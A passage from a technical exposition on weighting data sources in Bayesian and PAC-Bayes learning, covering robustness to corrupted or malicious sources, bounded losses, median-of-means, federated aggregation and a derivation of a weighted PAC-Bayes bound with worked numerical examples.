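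Cutting can also weaken the evidence for a correct conclusion. Carmona and Nicholls reanalysed data on farming around the first cities of Mesopotamia, in which the level of manuring was missing for about half the observations. The Bayes factor in favour of manuring decreasing as settlements grew was 5.5 with a full cut and 117 at a power of 0.82, the power with the best estimated predictive score. The cut analysis filled in the missing levels without using the link to settlement size, and the resulting noise pulled the estimated effect towards zero.

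The best power depends on what the learner wants to predict. Another of their examples combines surveys of human papillomavirus infection in 13 populations with counts of cervical cancer cases, where the model linking infection to cancer is suspect. The full cut predicted infections best because it kept the suspect model from affecting the estimated infection rates. Ordinary Bayes predicted cancer cases best because it let those estimates adjust to compensate for the model's errors. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) had found the same in *Better together?*, comparing only these two extremes. A power that suits predictions of cancer cases may therefore distort the estimated infection rates.

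## How weights protect against corrupted sources, and where they fail

The best weights derived so far assume that a bad source is off by some moderate amount. But a source can also be wrong without limit, because of a unit error, a software fault or a deliberate attack. To measure the damage, let $m$ be the centre of the posterior, and let the *influence* of source $k$ be the furthest that $m$ can move when someone replaces the source's $n_k$ observations with any others:

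$$I_k = \sup_{x_k'}\big|\,m(x_1,\dots,x_k',\dots,x_K) - m(x_1,\dots,x_k,\dots,x_K)\,\big|.$$

A learner that estimates the weights from data re-estimates them after the replacement. The learner is robust to source $k$ if $I_k$ is small, or at least finite.

### Fixed weights

For normal data, the posterior centre is $\sum_k \alpha_k \bar x_k$, so moving the average of source $k$ by $\Delta$ moves the centre by $\alpha_k\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ has no limit, any source with a positive fixed weight can move the centre arbitrarily far.

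If B's average in the running example moves from 1.5 to 11, the estimate rises from 1.25 to 6.0 at $w_B = 0.1$, and from 1.08 to 2.6 at $w_B = 1/51$, the best weight for an offset of 0.5. The posterior standard deviations stay at 0.158 and 0.204, so A's average of 1.0 is 32 standard deviations from the posterior centre at the first weight and 8 at the second. A normal prior on $\theta$ would not help much, because it acts like a fixed number of extra observations and only makes $\alpha_B$ smaller.

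A fixed weight therefore protects the learner only if the learner can bound the bias in advance. If B's offset is at most 0.5, B can count for up to 5 observations and the shift will stay below 0.1. If the offset could be as large as 10, B can count for only 0.2 of an observation under the same limit, which is too little to be of much use.

### Estimated weights

Weights estimated from the data can do much better. Under the exponential prior of Hobson and colleagues, a source's weight falls as its residuals grow. For three sources of 20 observations each, with averages of 1, 1 and 11 and sample variances of 1, equal weights give an estimate of 4.33. The estimated weights give about 1.05, because the third source's weight drops to 0.011. The posterior has a second peak near 11, but it is lower by a factor of about $e^{49}$.

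In this example, if the third source keeps its sample variance of 1, it can move the estimate by at most 0.28, which happens when its average is about 2.3. Beyond that, a more extreme source does less harm, because the drop in its weight more than offsets its greater distance.

An attacker could gain weight by reporting values with a variance below 1. Suppose the third source reports the value 3 twenty times. When $\theta$ is near 3, its residuals are almost zero, so its estimated weight is about 10, while the two honest sources get 0.23 each. The estimate moves to 2.91, and more than 99% of the posterior probability is near the fabricated value. If every weight is capped at 1, the third source can move the estimate by about 0.8 at most. A cap is therefore useful whenever the learner does not control how the sources report their data.

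Since the method favours the larger source, it also fails when that source is the bad one. With 20 good observations averaging 1 and 200 bad ones averaging 11, the good source gets a weight of 0.011 and the estimate is 10.99, slightly worse than the 10.09 from ordinary pooling. The result depends on the number of observations rather than the number of sources, so it would take ten good sources of 20 observations each to bring the higher peak back to 1.

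No weighting formula can always protect against a corrupt source. Suppose two sources average 1 and 11, and one of them is corrupt. The data are the same whether the truth is 1 and the second source is corrupt, or the truth is 11 and the first is. Any estimate is therefore at least 5 away from the truth in one of the two cases. The same argument applies whenever half of the sources could be corrupt. Without a trusted source, or an assumption that most sources are sound, the learner cannot tell from the data which sources are corrupt.

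Trusting one source limits how far another can move the estimate. Suppose the learner trusts A and chooses B's weight by how well B predicts A's data, as with the normalised power prior. If the averages differ by $g$ and the estimated weight is below 1, B moves the estimate away from A's average by $1/(20g)$. When B's average is 11, the estimate is 1.005. The largest possible move is 0.213, when $g$ is 0.235. For normal data, this maximum is always below the trusted source's standard error, here 0.224, however large B is.

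If the learner relies on a majority instead, it should take into account whether the sources in that majority share an origin. Suppose A averages 1, while B and C both average 11. Each source is corrupt with probability 0.1, and two independent errors would agree with probability 0.01. The odds are then 900 to 1 that A is corrupt rather than B and C. But if B and C both got their readings from one laboratory, which is corrupt with probability 0.1, the odds are even. Agreement between sources with a common origin is therefore weak evidence.

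### Bounding the loss

The reason a fixed weight fails is the log loss, which grows without limit as an observation becomes less likely. Zecchin, Park and colleagues, in *Robust PACm*, replace it with a generalised version,

$$\ell_\delta(\theta,x) = \frac{1 - p(x\mid\theta)^\delta}{\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta \le 1,$$

which approaches the log loss as $\delta$ goes to zero but never exceeds $1/\delta$. An observation very far from the model's predictions adds a nearly constant loss, so it stops pulling on the estimate. Their bound on the risk under the clean distribution keeps a term for contamination that does not vanish as the sample grows.

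A fixed weight is much more useful when the loss is bounded, because it then limits how much a source can count. With B at 11 again, $\delta = 1/2$ and a wide but proper prior, the posterior density has separate peaks near 1 and 11, whose heights depend on the borrowed sample sizes. A flat prior no longer works, because the bounded loss does not make the posterior density fall to zero far from the data. At $w_B = 1/51$, B counts for 3.9 observations against A's 20, so the density at 1 is more than ten million times the density at 11. At $w_B = 0.1$, the sources count equally and the peaks have the same height. At full weight, B's peak is far higher.

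### Bad records and bad sources

The right protection depends on how the corruption is spread. Suppose ten hospitals measure a quantity whose true mean is 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table compares typical estimates from pooling, a method that treats each hospital as a unit, and a method that treats each record as a unit. The bounded loss uses $\delta = 1/2$.

| Corruption | Pooling | Median of the hospitals' averages | Bounded loss on each record |
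|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 20 records in every hospital read 11 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One hospital's 20 records average 11 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| Three hospitals' records are all 0.5 too high, with 200 records per hospital | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

When every source contains a few bad records, the learner needs protection at the level of individual records. The median of the averages does not help in the first row because every average is wrong by the same amount. Estimated source weights would not help either, since all ten hospitals would get the same low weight, which would widen the posterior but leave its centre at 2.0.

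When a few sources are wholly bad, both kinds of protection can work if the errors are large and the bad records are a small share of the total. The third row is harder. An offset of half a standard deviation is again hard to see in single records, and the bounded loss does no better than pooling. The average of 200 such records is seven standard errors too high, but only a method that compares whole sources can use that information. This kind of corruption seems more likely in practice than a hospital whose records are all absurd, since somebody would probably notice absurd records.

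### Reweighting observations

One way to protect against bad records is to give each record its own weight. Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, choose the weights that make the data fit the model best, within a fixed budget. With weights $v_i$ that sum to one over $n$ observations, they minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\log\frac{n\,v_i\,\hat p(x_i)}{p(x_i\mid\theta)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|v_i - \frac1n\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

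over both the weights and $\theta$, where $\hat p$ is an estimate of the data's density. The constraint lets the learner move a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ from some observations to others. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best weights for the current $\theta$, then maximises the weighted likelihood to get a new $\theta$.

The theory assumes independent observations from one distribution, which lies within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the model. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This assumption covers the case where a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records can come from any distribution. In large samples, the fitted distribution is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the distribution of the clean records. For a normal mean with 5% bad records, the error is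 at most about a quarter of the noise standard deviation.

The same paper also helps explain when raising the likelihood to a power protects against corrupted data. An earlier method, the *coarsened posterior*, conditions on the observed data being close to data from the model, rather than exactly equal to them. If closeness means a small KL divergence and the permitted distance has an exponential prior, the result is approximately a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power below 1. Such a power therefore allows for a small KL misfit, but it does not protect against a few extreme outliers, which can make the KL divergence enormous while the total variation distance stays small.

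Dewaskar and colleagues tested their method on a study of micro-credit in Mexico, which surveyed 16,560 households after a lender had expanded into randomly chosen areas. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates that access to credit changed household profits by $-4.55$ dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changes the estimate to 0.4. Removing another 14, chosen for their effect on the result, changes the estimate to $-6.01$ with a standard error of 2.57, which would be a statistically significant loss. The reweighted estimate, which gives less weight to about 1% of households, is 0.6.

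The procedure automatically chose $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the point where allowing more reweighting stopped improving the fit much. The estimate was also stable for larger values of $\varepsilon$. However, the paper's guarantees do not cover regressions such as this one, so the evidence for the method here is empirical.

### Medians of blocks

Minsker and Yao (2022), in *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference*, later published as *Generalized Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference* (2025), protect the posterior by splitting the data into blocks:

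1. Divide the $N$ observations into $k$ blocks of equal size.
2. In each block, compute the average loss at $\theta$ minus the average loss at a fixed reference value.
3. Combine the $k$ differences with a smooth version of the median.
4. Multiply the result by $N$ and use it in place of the total negative log likelihood.

A minority of extreme blocks has little effect on the median. If an adversary replaces some observations with arbitrary values, the error in the posterior's peak does not depend on how extreme those values are, provided the number replaced is at most a constant fraction of $k$. Without corruption, the posterior approaches the same normal distribution as the ordinary posterior as the sample grows, so the protection loses no precision in the limit. The proofs require independent observations from one distribution, a correct model for the clean data and a bounded parameter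 space.

In one test, Minsker and Yao drew 1,000 observations with mean $-30$ and replaced 40 of them with values near 10,000, which raised the average to about 371. The robust posterior stayed near $-30$, provided there were enough blocks.

That condition matters because, when the number of outliers is unknown, they recommend about $\sqrt N$ blocks, which is 32 here. With 40 bad records placed at random, only about 28% of 32 blocks would be clean, so most of the values entering the median would be wrong. With 80 blocks, about 61% would be clean. Their rule therefore gives too few blocks for 4% corruption in a sample of this size, and a learner who fears more than a handful of bad records should use smaller blocks.

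The blocks should also follow the likely pattern of corruption. Suppose all the records from one of ten hospitals are corrupted. If each hospital is its own block, nine blocks are clean, but if the learner shuffles the 200 records into ten blocks of 20, only about 12% of the blocks are likely to be clean. Keeping each source in its own block lets the method protect against bad sources. However, the method assumes a single distribution, and uncorrupted sources that differ from one another violate that assumption.

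### Comparing parameters by bounded contrasts

A third approach changes how the learner compares parameter values. The log likelihood ratio between $\theta'$ and $\theta$ adds up $\log r$ over the observations, where $r = p(x\mid\theta')/p(x\mid\theta)$, and a single observation can dominate the sum. The *rho-posterior* of Baraud and Birgé replaces the logarithm with

$$\psi(r) = \frac{\sqrt r - 1}{\sqrt r + 1},$$

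which always lies between $-1$ and 1. When $r$ is close to 1, $4\psi(r)$ is almost equal to $\log r$, so ordinary observations count much as before. Each $\theta$ gets a score from the competitor $\theta'$ that beats it by the most, and the posterior favours values that no competitor beats by much.

Finding the strongest competitor for every $\theta$ is too slow in practice. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) replaces the maximum with a smooth average that gives the strongest competitors the most weight. It then approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, such as a normal.

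Their guarantee uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a model with $d$ parameters, the average squared distance between the posterior's models and the true distribution is at most 104 times that of the best model in the family, plus a term of order $d\log(n)/n$. The guarantee requires no assumption about the type of contamination.

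The constant of 104 seriously limits the bound. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records lie far from the rest, the best model's squared distance is about $\varepsilon/2$, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is above about 2%.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In one, Khribch and Alquier fitted a smooth curve to 200 points and replaced the noise on a share of them with errors of at least six standard deviations. As this share rose from 0 to 10%, the risk of their method rose from 0.07 to 0.14, while the risks of least squares and ordinary Bayes rose to more than 2. However, the experiments used $n/2$ for the overall strength of the data. The theorem uses $n/8$ and does not hold for values as large as $n/2$, so the results do not test it, though they are good evidence that the method works.

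A version of the bound applies to several sources because it covers independent observations with different distributions. It averages the squared distance over observations, so B's 200 measurements count ten times as much as A's 20. Like the bounded loss at full weight, the method protects the majority of the records, whichever source they come from.

### Robust losses on separate clients

*Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2025) keeps the data with separate clients and lets each client choose a robust loss, such as the bounded loss above, to protect against corruption in its own records. In each round, a client receives the current posterior from the server and removes its own earlier contribution to avoid counting its data twice. It then updates on its data with the robust loss and sends back the change in the log posterior, which the server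 adds to the other clients' changes.

Mildner and colleagues prove that if every client's loss is robust to a small amount of contamination, so is the server's posterior. To define robustness, suppose someone mixes identical records into the data so that they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. The loss is robust if its rate of change at $\varepsilon = 0$ has a bound that holds whatever value those records take, and if this bound, multiplied by the prior density, is itself bounded over $\theta$ and has a finite integral. This is a much weaker property than a small $I_k$, because a derivative at zero contamination does not show what happens when someone replaces a whole source.

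They trained neural networks on handwritten digits after changing 10% of the training labels, with the data split evenly among the clients. Accuracy on clean test images was:

| Method | 10 clients | 3 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss and KL divergence | 95.56% | 96.68% |
| Robust loss | 97.06% | 98.04% |
| Robust loss and a different divergence from the prior | 97.50% | 98.13% |
| Federated averaging, without a posterior | 96.64% | 96.34% |

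Most of the improvement comes from the loss. The figures slightly overstate performance because they come from each method's best round. The bad labels were spread over all the clients, so the experiment tests protection against bad records, not bad clients.

Mildner and colleagues warn that robust methods may discard rare but genuine cases, which could represent minority groups. This risk applies to every method that discounts poorly fitting data, because an unusual patient's record can fit as poorly as a typing error.

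### Malicious clients

A malicious client can ignore the robust loss and send the server any change. Since the server adds up the changes, one such client can move the posterior anywhere. Mildner and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest replacing the sum with a robust aggregation method.

Engineers call clients that may send anything *Byzantine*. The usual defences drop suspicious clients and give the rest equal weight. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn the relative weights together with the model instead. With $K$ clients, they solve

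$$\min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\ \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_k\hat R_k(\theta) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k = 1,\quad 0\le\alpha_k\le t,$$

with at most $s$ of the weights above zero. The two limits are essential. Without them, all the weight would go to the client with the lowest reported loss, much as the raw likelihood pushes weights to the ends of their range. A malicious client could then take over by reporting a loss of zero. If $b$ clients may be malicious, setting $s = K-b$ and $t = 1/(K-b)$ makes the method drop $b$ clients and weight the others equally. A larger $t$ lets the weights differ among the clients it keeps.

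In each round, the server takes a trial step and requests the clients' losses and gradients at the new point. It raises the weights of clients whose earlier gradients agree with the weighted average of the new ones and lowers the weights of clients with high losses. It then keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the limits and takes the real step. This requires two exchanges per round instead of one.

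The main guarantee holds even if malicious clients know everything about the system and cooperate, but it requires an honest majority, with $2b + 2 \le K$. The server must also clip the gradients so that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The expected combined gradient is then within a bounded distance of the honest clients' average. The bound grows with the number of malicious clients and with the differences among the honest ones, and it does not shrink to zero as the clients use more data per step.

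Parsa and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated clients, up to 80 of them malicious, with labels spread unevenly among the clients. When 80 clients trained on false labels, the method reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 62.2% for the best existing defence. When the malicious clients sent reversed gradients and the labels were spread more unevenly, the accuracies were 59.4% and 56.2%. The method only matched the strongest existing defences against an attack that makes small changes designed to look legitimate. The third row of the hospital table shows the same difficulty, since no single record there looked wrong.

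The method produces a single model rather than a posterior, so it gives no measure of uncertainty. It also designates no source as the target, so like other rules that reduce the weight of sources with high losses, it may drop the hospital for which the learner wants predictions. A learner with a trusted target source should fix that source's weight and let only the others vary.

### Sources that are partly corrupt

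Dropping a whole source can also waste good information. A mixture model describes a population as several subgroups, and a machine may estimate some subgroups correctly and others badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions*. An earlier method keeps or drops all of a machine's estimates together, and it needs more than half of the machines to have no corrupt estimates. Suppose six hospitals each estimate five subgroups, and five of the hospitals have one corrupt estimate each, all for different subgroups. Only one hospital has no corrupt estimates, so the condition fails, although five of the six estimates for every subgroup are correct.

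The method filters each subgroup separately. It first matches the subgroups across machines, since one machine's first subgroup may be another's third. To do this, it tries each machine as the reference and chooses the one whose subgroup estimates are closest to a majority of the matching estimates. It then drops estimates that are too far from the reference and combines the rest. This requires that a majority of the estimates for every subgroup be uncorrupted, and that at least one machine have only uncorrupted estimates. The server doesn't need to know which machine that is or how many estimates are corrupt.

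If the corrupt estimates are far enough from the correct ones, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would if the server used only the correct estimates. The proof assumes that the data were divided among the machines at random. Patients are not divided among hospitals at random, so a filter of this kind could treat a real difference between populations as corruption.

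## A PAC-Bayes bound for the weighted posterior

The error tables in the earlier sections relied on knowing the true offsets. These are unknown for real data, so the learner needs a bound on the true risk that it can compute without them. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds require only the empirical risk and the posterior's divergence from the prior.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. All observations are independent, and those in source $k$ come from $P_k$. The learner fixes the prior $\pi$, the relative weights $\alpha_k$ and the overall strength $\lambda$ before seeing any data. Write $R_\alpha(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$ for the weighted risk and $\hat R_\alpha(\theta)$ for its empirical version. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $\rho$ over $\theta$ satisfies

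$$\mathbb{E}_\rho R_\alpha(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho \hat R_\alpha(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k^2}{n_k}.$$

The last sum is $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, the inverse of the variance-based effective sample size.

### Proof

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves the bound for a single dataset. The same four steps work for weighted sources.

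**Hoeffding's lemma.** If a variable $X$ lies between 0 and 1, then $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(\mathbb{E}X - X)} \le e^{t^2/8}$ for every $t$. At a fixed $\theta$, each observation from source $k$ enters $\hat R_\alpha$ with coefficient $\alpha_k/n_k$. Setting $t = \lambda\alpha_k/n_k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda\alpha_k}{n_k}\big[R_k(\theta) - \ell(\theta,x_{k,i})\big]\Big\} \le \exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda^2\alpha_k^2}{8n_k^2}\Big\}.$$

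**Independence.** The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. Source $k$ contributes $n_k$ equal factors, so

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\big\{\lambda[R_\alpha(\theta) - \hat R_\alpha(\theta)]\big\} \le \exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda^2}{8}\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k^2}{n_k}\Big\} = \exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda^2}{8n_{\text{eff}}}\Big\}.$$

The sources can have different distributions, because this step needs only independence.

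**Change of measure.** The optimisation form of Bayes' rule implies that, for any function $h$ and any $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho h(\theta) \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log\mathbb{E}_\pi e^{h(\theta)}.$$

With $h = \lambda(R_\alpha - \hat R_\alpha)$, the right-hand side depends on the data only through $\xi = \mathbb{E}_\pi e^{h(\theta)}$ and possibly $\rho$. Since the prior $\pi$ was fixed in advance, we can swap the expectations over $\theta$ and over datasets, so the previous step gives $\mathbb{E}\,\xi \le e^{\lambda^2/8n_{\text{eff}}}$.

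By Markov's inequality, a positive random variable exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\log\xi \le \lambda^2/(8n_{\text{eff}}) + \log(1/\delta)$. Substituting this bound into the change of measure and dividing by $\lambda$ completes the proof.

The only random event in the proof is that $\xi$ is not too large, and $\xi$ does not depend on $\rho$. The bound therefore holds for every $\rho$ simultaneously, including any that the learner chooses after seeing the data.

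### The posterior that minimises the bound

Only two terms of the bound depend on $\rho$, and multiplying them by $\lambda$ gives $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\hat R_\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$. This is the objective that the weighted posterior minimises. The minimiser is

$$\rho^*(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\exp\{-\lambda\hat R_\alpha(\theta)\} = \pi(\theta)\prod_k\exp\Big\{-\frac{\lambda\alpha_k}{n_k}\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_{k,i})\Big\},$$

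and under log loss it is the weighted posterior with $w_k = \lambda\alpha_k/n_k$. (Log loss needs some further work, since it can exceed 1.)

The bound separates the two effects of a likelihood weight. The relative weights $\alpha_k$ determine which mixture of risks is bounded and the effective number of observations, while $\lambda$ determines how strongly divergence from the prior counts relative to sampling error.

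At the minimiser, the empirical risk and the KL term add up to $-(\log Z_w)/\lambda$, where $Z_w$ is the normalising constant of the weighted posterior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) derive this in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* for one dataset at full weight, where $Z_w$ is the ordinary marginal likelihood. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that the model with the largest marginal likelihood has the strongest guarantee. With other weights, a larger $Z_w$ still gives a smaller bound at fixed $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. A learner who compares $M$ models this way should replace $\delta$ by $\delta/M$.

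### The size of the gap

Let $\kappa = \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(1/\delta)$. The gap between the bound and the empirical risk is $\kappa/\lambda + \lambda/(8n_{\text{eff}})$. It is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n_{\text{eff}}\kappa}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

In the running example, suppose $\kappa = 8$. At 95% confidence, $\log(1/\delta)$ is 3, which leaves 5 nats for the divergence from the prior.

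| Relative weights of A and B | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Best $\lambda$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 and 10/11 (pooling) | 220 | 119 | 0.135 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 72.7 | 68 | 0.235 |
| 1 and 0 (A alone) | 20 | 36 | 0.447 |

These gaps are large for an error rate, but the sample is small. Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 observations, where the best empirical error of 0.26 leads to a bound of 0.322. In another example, he considers a neural network with about a million weights, each either $-1$ or $+1$, and 10,000 training images. The formula then gives a bound above 5, which is called *vacuous* because an error rate can't exceed 1.

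### Why ordinary Bayes leaves a slack of 1/8

Since $w_k = \lambda\alpha_k/n_k$, the last term of the bound can also be written as

$$\frac{\lambda}{8n_{\text{eff}}} = \frac18\sum_k\alpha_k w_k .$$

The slack is one eighth of the average likelihood weight. With weights of 1 on A and 0.1 on B, the average is 0.55 and the slack is 0.069. Ordinary Bayes has $w_k = 1$ for every source, so its slack is $1/8$ however much data the learner collects. Germain and colleagues give $1/2$ because they use a looser constant in Hoeffding's lemma. They point out that the bound converges when $\lambda = \sqrt n$. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes that the bound doesn't converge when $\lambda = n$, although that is the version most closely linked to Bayesian inference.

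This doesn't show that ordinary Bayes predicts badly. The theorem covers every $\rho$, so the learner can compute the ordinary posterior and certify it with a smaller $\lambda$. Suppose A has 2,000 measurements and B has 20,000, and $\kappa$ is still 8. At $\lambda = 22{,}000$ the gap is 0.125, and at $\lambda = 1{,}187$ it is 0.0135 for the same posterior.

The learner also should not automatically use $\lambda = 1{,}187$ to compute the posterior. That would give every likelihood a weight of 0.054 and make the posterior about four times wider, even if the model were correct and the sources agreed. Alquier warns that when a bound is not tight, the $\lambda$ that minimises it will probably not perform well in practice.

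Hoeffding's lemma also uses the worst-case variance of the loss. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an alternative for losses that satisfy a *Bernstein condition*, which roughly means that parameter values with nearly the lowest risk also have nearly the same loss on most observations. The likelihood weight can then stay at a small constant instead of shrinking as data accumulate. But the result holds on average over datasets rather than with high probability, and the condition depends on the unknown data distribution.

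### When the loss has no upper limit

Log loss breaks the first assumption of the proof. For normal data with noise of standard deviation 1, the loss is $(x-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant. If the source's mean is $\mu$, Hoeffding's bound $e^{t^2/8}$ becomes $e^{t^2s^2/2}$ with $s^2 = \tfrac12 + (\theta-\mu)^2$. Losses with a bound of this form are called *sub-Gaussian*, and for them the slack is $\lambda s^2/(2n_{\text{eff}})$ instead of $\lambda/(8n_{\text{eff}})$. But $s^2$ grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from $\mu$, so no single value of $s^2$ works for every $\theta$.

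The average over the prior can then be infinite. With a standard normal prior and pooled data, $\mathbb{E}\,\xi$ is finite only if $\lambda^2 < n + \lambda$. For 220 measurements, $\lambda$ must be below 15.3, which corresponds to weights below 0.07. Ordinary Bayes uses $\lambda = 220$. Above the limit, Markov's inequality gives no useful bound.

Germain and colleagues try to cover such cases by assuming that the loss is *sub-gamma*, meaning that its exponential moments are no larger than those of a gamma variable. Their proof has a gap because it averages over the prior separately for each observation and then multiplies the results, although all the observations share one $\theta$. In the example above, their condition holds for a single observation at full weight, yet the expectation for all 220 is infinite. The proof works if the condition holds at every $\theta$ with the same constants.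 Even then, as *A Parsimonious Tour* observes, whether the assumption holds depends on the unknown true distribution of the data.

There are several ways to repair the bound, each with its own cost:

- The learner can restrict $\theta$. If every allowed value is within 2 of both source means, then $s^2 \le 4.5$, and the gap for pooling at $\kappa = 8$ is 0.57 nats. A shift of 0.5 in the mean changes the risk by only 0.125 nats, so this is too loose to detect B's offset.
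- For class labels, the learner can set a floor on the predicted probabilities. With a floor of 0.0001, log loss has a range of 9.2 nats, and the pooled gap becomes 1.24 nats.
- The learner can switch to the bounded loss that protects against corrupted records. With its tuning constant at 1/2, that loss has a range of only 1.26 in this model, and the pooled gap is 0.17.
- A robust estimate can replace the average loss. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) takes this approach for losses with frequent extreme values.

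Most of these repairs change the posterior that minimises the bound. The last one, for example, leads to a "robust" posterior built from the new estimate. The learner can instead fit the ordinary weighted posterior under log loss and bound its risk under another loss, such as classification error. This is valid because the theorem covers every $\rho$, but this posterior no longer minimises the bound.

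Some methods need only the minimiser of the bound, not its value. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* uses a sub-Gaussian bound at $\lambda = n$. This leaves a slack of $s^2/2$ per observation, but the slack is constant, so it does not affect which model weights minimise the bound.

### When the sources are dependent

Duplicated records violate the independence assumption, but a shared bias does not. If a faulty instrument raises every measurement in B by 0.5, the measurements are still independent draws from B's distribution, and the bound applies to the risk under that distribution, which includes the fault.

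*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a repair based on Hölder's inequality, which bounds the expectation of a product without assuming independence between its factors. With the best choice of exponents, the slack becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{8}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big)^2 .$$

In effect, the sources' standard errors add, whereas under independence their variances would add. Suppose a hospital and a registry report the same 200 records and each gets a relative weight of 1/2. The original formula counts 400 observations, and this one correctly counts 200. If the sources are independent, this formula is looser than necessary. For ten sources of 20 observations each, it reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 20 and makes the gap 3.2 times larger.

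A learner who knows how strongly the sources depend on each other can do better. If the gaps between true and empirical risk have a correlation of 0.1 across ten equal sources, the sources count as 5.3 independent ones. But the learner never observes these gaps, and the correlation between observed scores is not a reliable substitute. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* therefore recommends estimating the dependence from separate calibration data and deliberately erring on the high side. The probability that this estimate is still too low adds to $\delta$.

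### When the learner chooses the weights from the data

The relative weights in the bound don't have to match those in the posterior. A learner can estimate the likelihood weights from all the data, by any method, and use the result as $\rho$. The bound remains valid as long as the $\alpha_k$ and $\lambda$ in the *certificate* were fixed in advance. For example, the learner could use B's data with an estimated weight and certify the risk on A alone. The drawback is that only A's 20 observations would count towards $n_{\text{eff}}$.

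The certificate need not hold if the learner chooses the certificate's own weights after seeing the data, because the learner may pick a combination whose empirical risk is low by luck. The same applies to $\lambda$, whose best value depends on $\kappa$ and hence usually on the data.

The learner can require the bound to hold at once for all $M$ candidates in a finite list, which adds $\log M$ to $\kappa$. Alquier shows that a grid of $\lambda$ values from 1 to $n$ in steps of one adds $\log n$. A grid of powers of $e$ adds only about $\log\log n$, but it sometimes misses the best value.

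The following gaps are for equal relative weights in the running example, with $\kappa = 8$ before any additions.

| What the learner does | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fixes the relative weights and the best $\lambda$ in advance | 0.235 |
| Chooses $\lambda$ from the powers of two between 1 and 256 | 0.269 |
| Also chooses A's relative weight from 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 0.307 |
| Chooses any relative weights, using a separate bound for each source | 0.348 |

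The last row uses a version of the bound that has no $\lambda$ and replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(2\sqrt{n_k}/\delta)$. Each source gets half of the permitted failure probability, and averaging the two bounds with any weights gives a valid bound.

The penalty for choosing weights from a list of candidates grows with the number of sources. Ten sources with relative weights in steps of a tenth have 92,378 possible combinations, which adds 11.4 to $\kappa$ and more than doubles it. The learner could instead choose the weights on half of the data and compute the bound on the other half, which multiplies the gap by about 1.4.

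Tharakan and Fischione (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints*, bound the risk on mixtures of clients. For a fixed mixture, their bound has the same effective sample size. To protect whichever client the model serves worst, they require the bound to hold for every mixture, which reduces the effective sample size to that of the smallest client. In the running example that is 20, as if A were the only source.

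### When the learner chooses the prior from the data

The proof fails if the prior $\pi$ is fitted to the data used to compute the bound, because we can then no longer swap the order of averaging over $\theta$ and over datasets. The prior can be fitted to other data, so a power prior built from B can serve as $\pi$ in a bound for A.

Suppose B has a weight of 0.1. Its power prior is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.224, and the final posterior has mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.158. The KL divergence between them is 0.72 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap on A at 95% confidence is 0.305 at the best $\lambda$. If the learner used A alone with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the gap would be 0.397. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a smaller bound, because moving the posterior towards B may raise the empirical risk on A.

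### Bounds for federated learning

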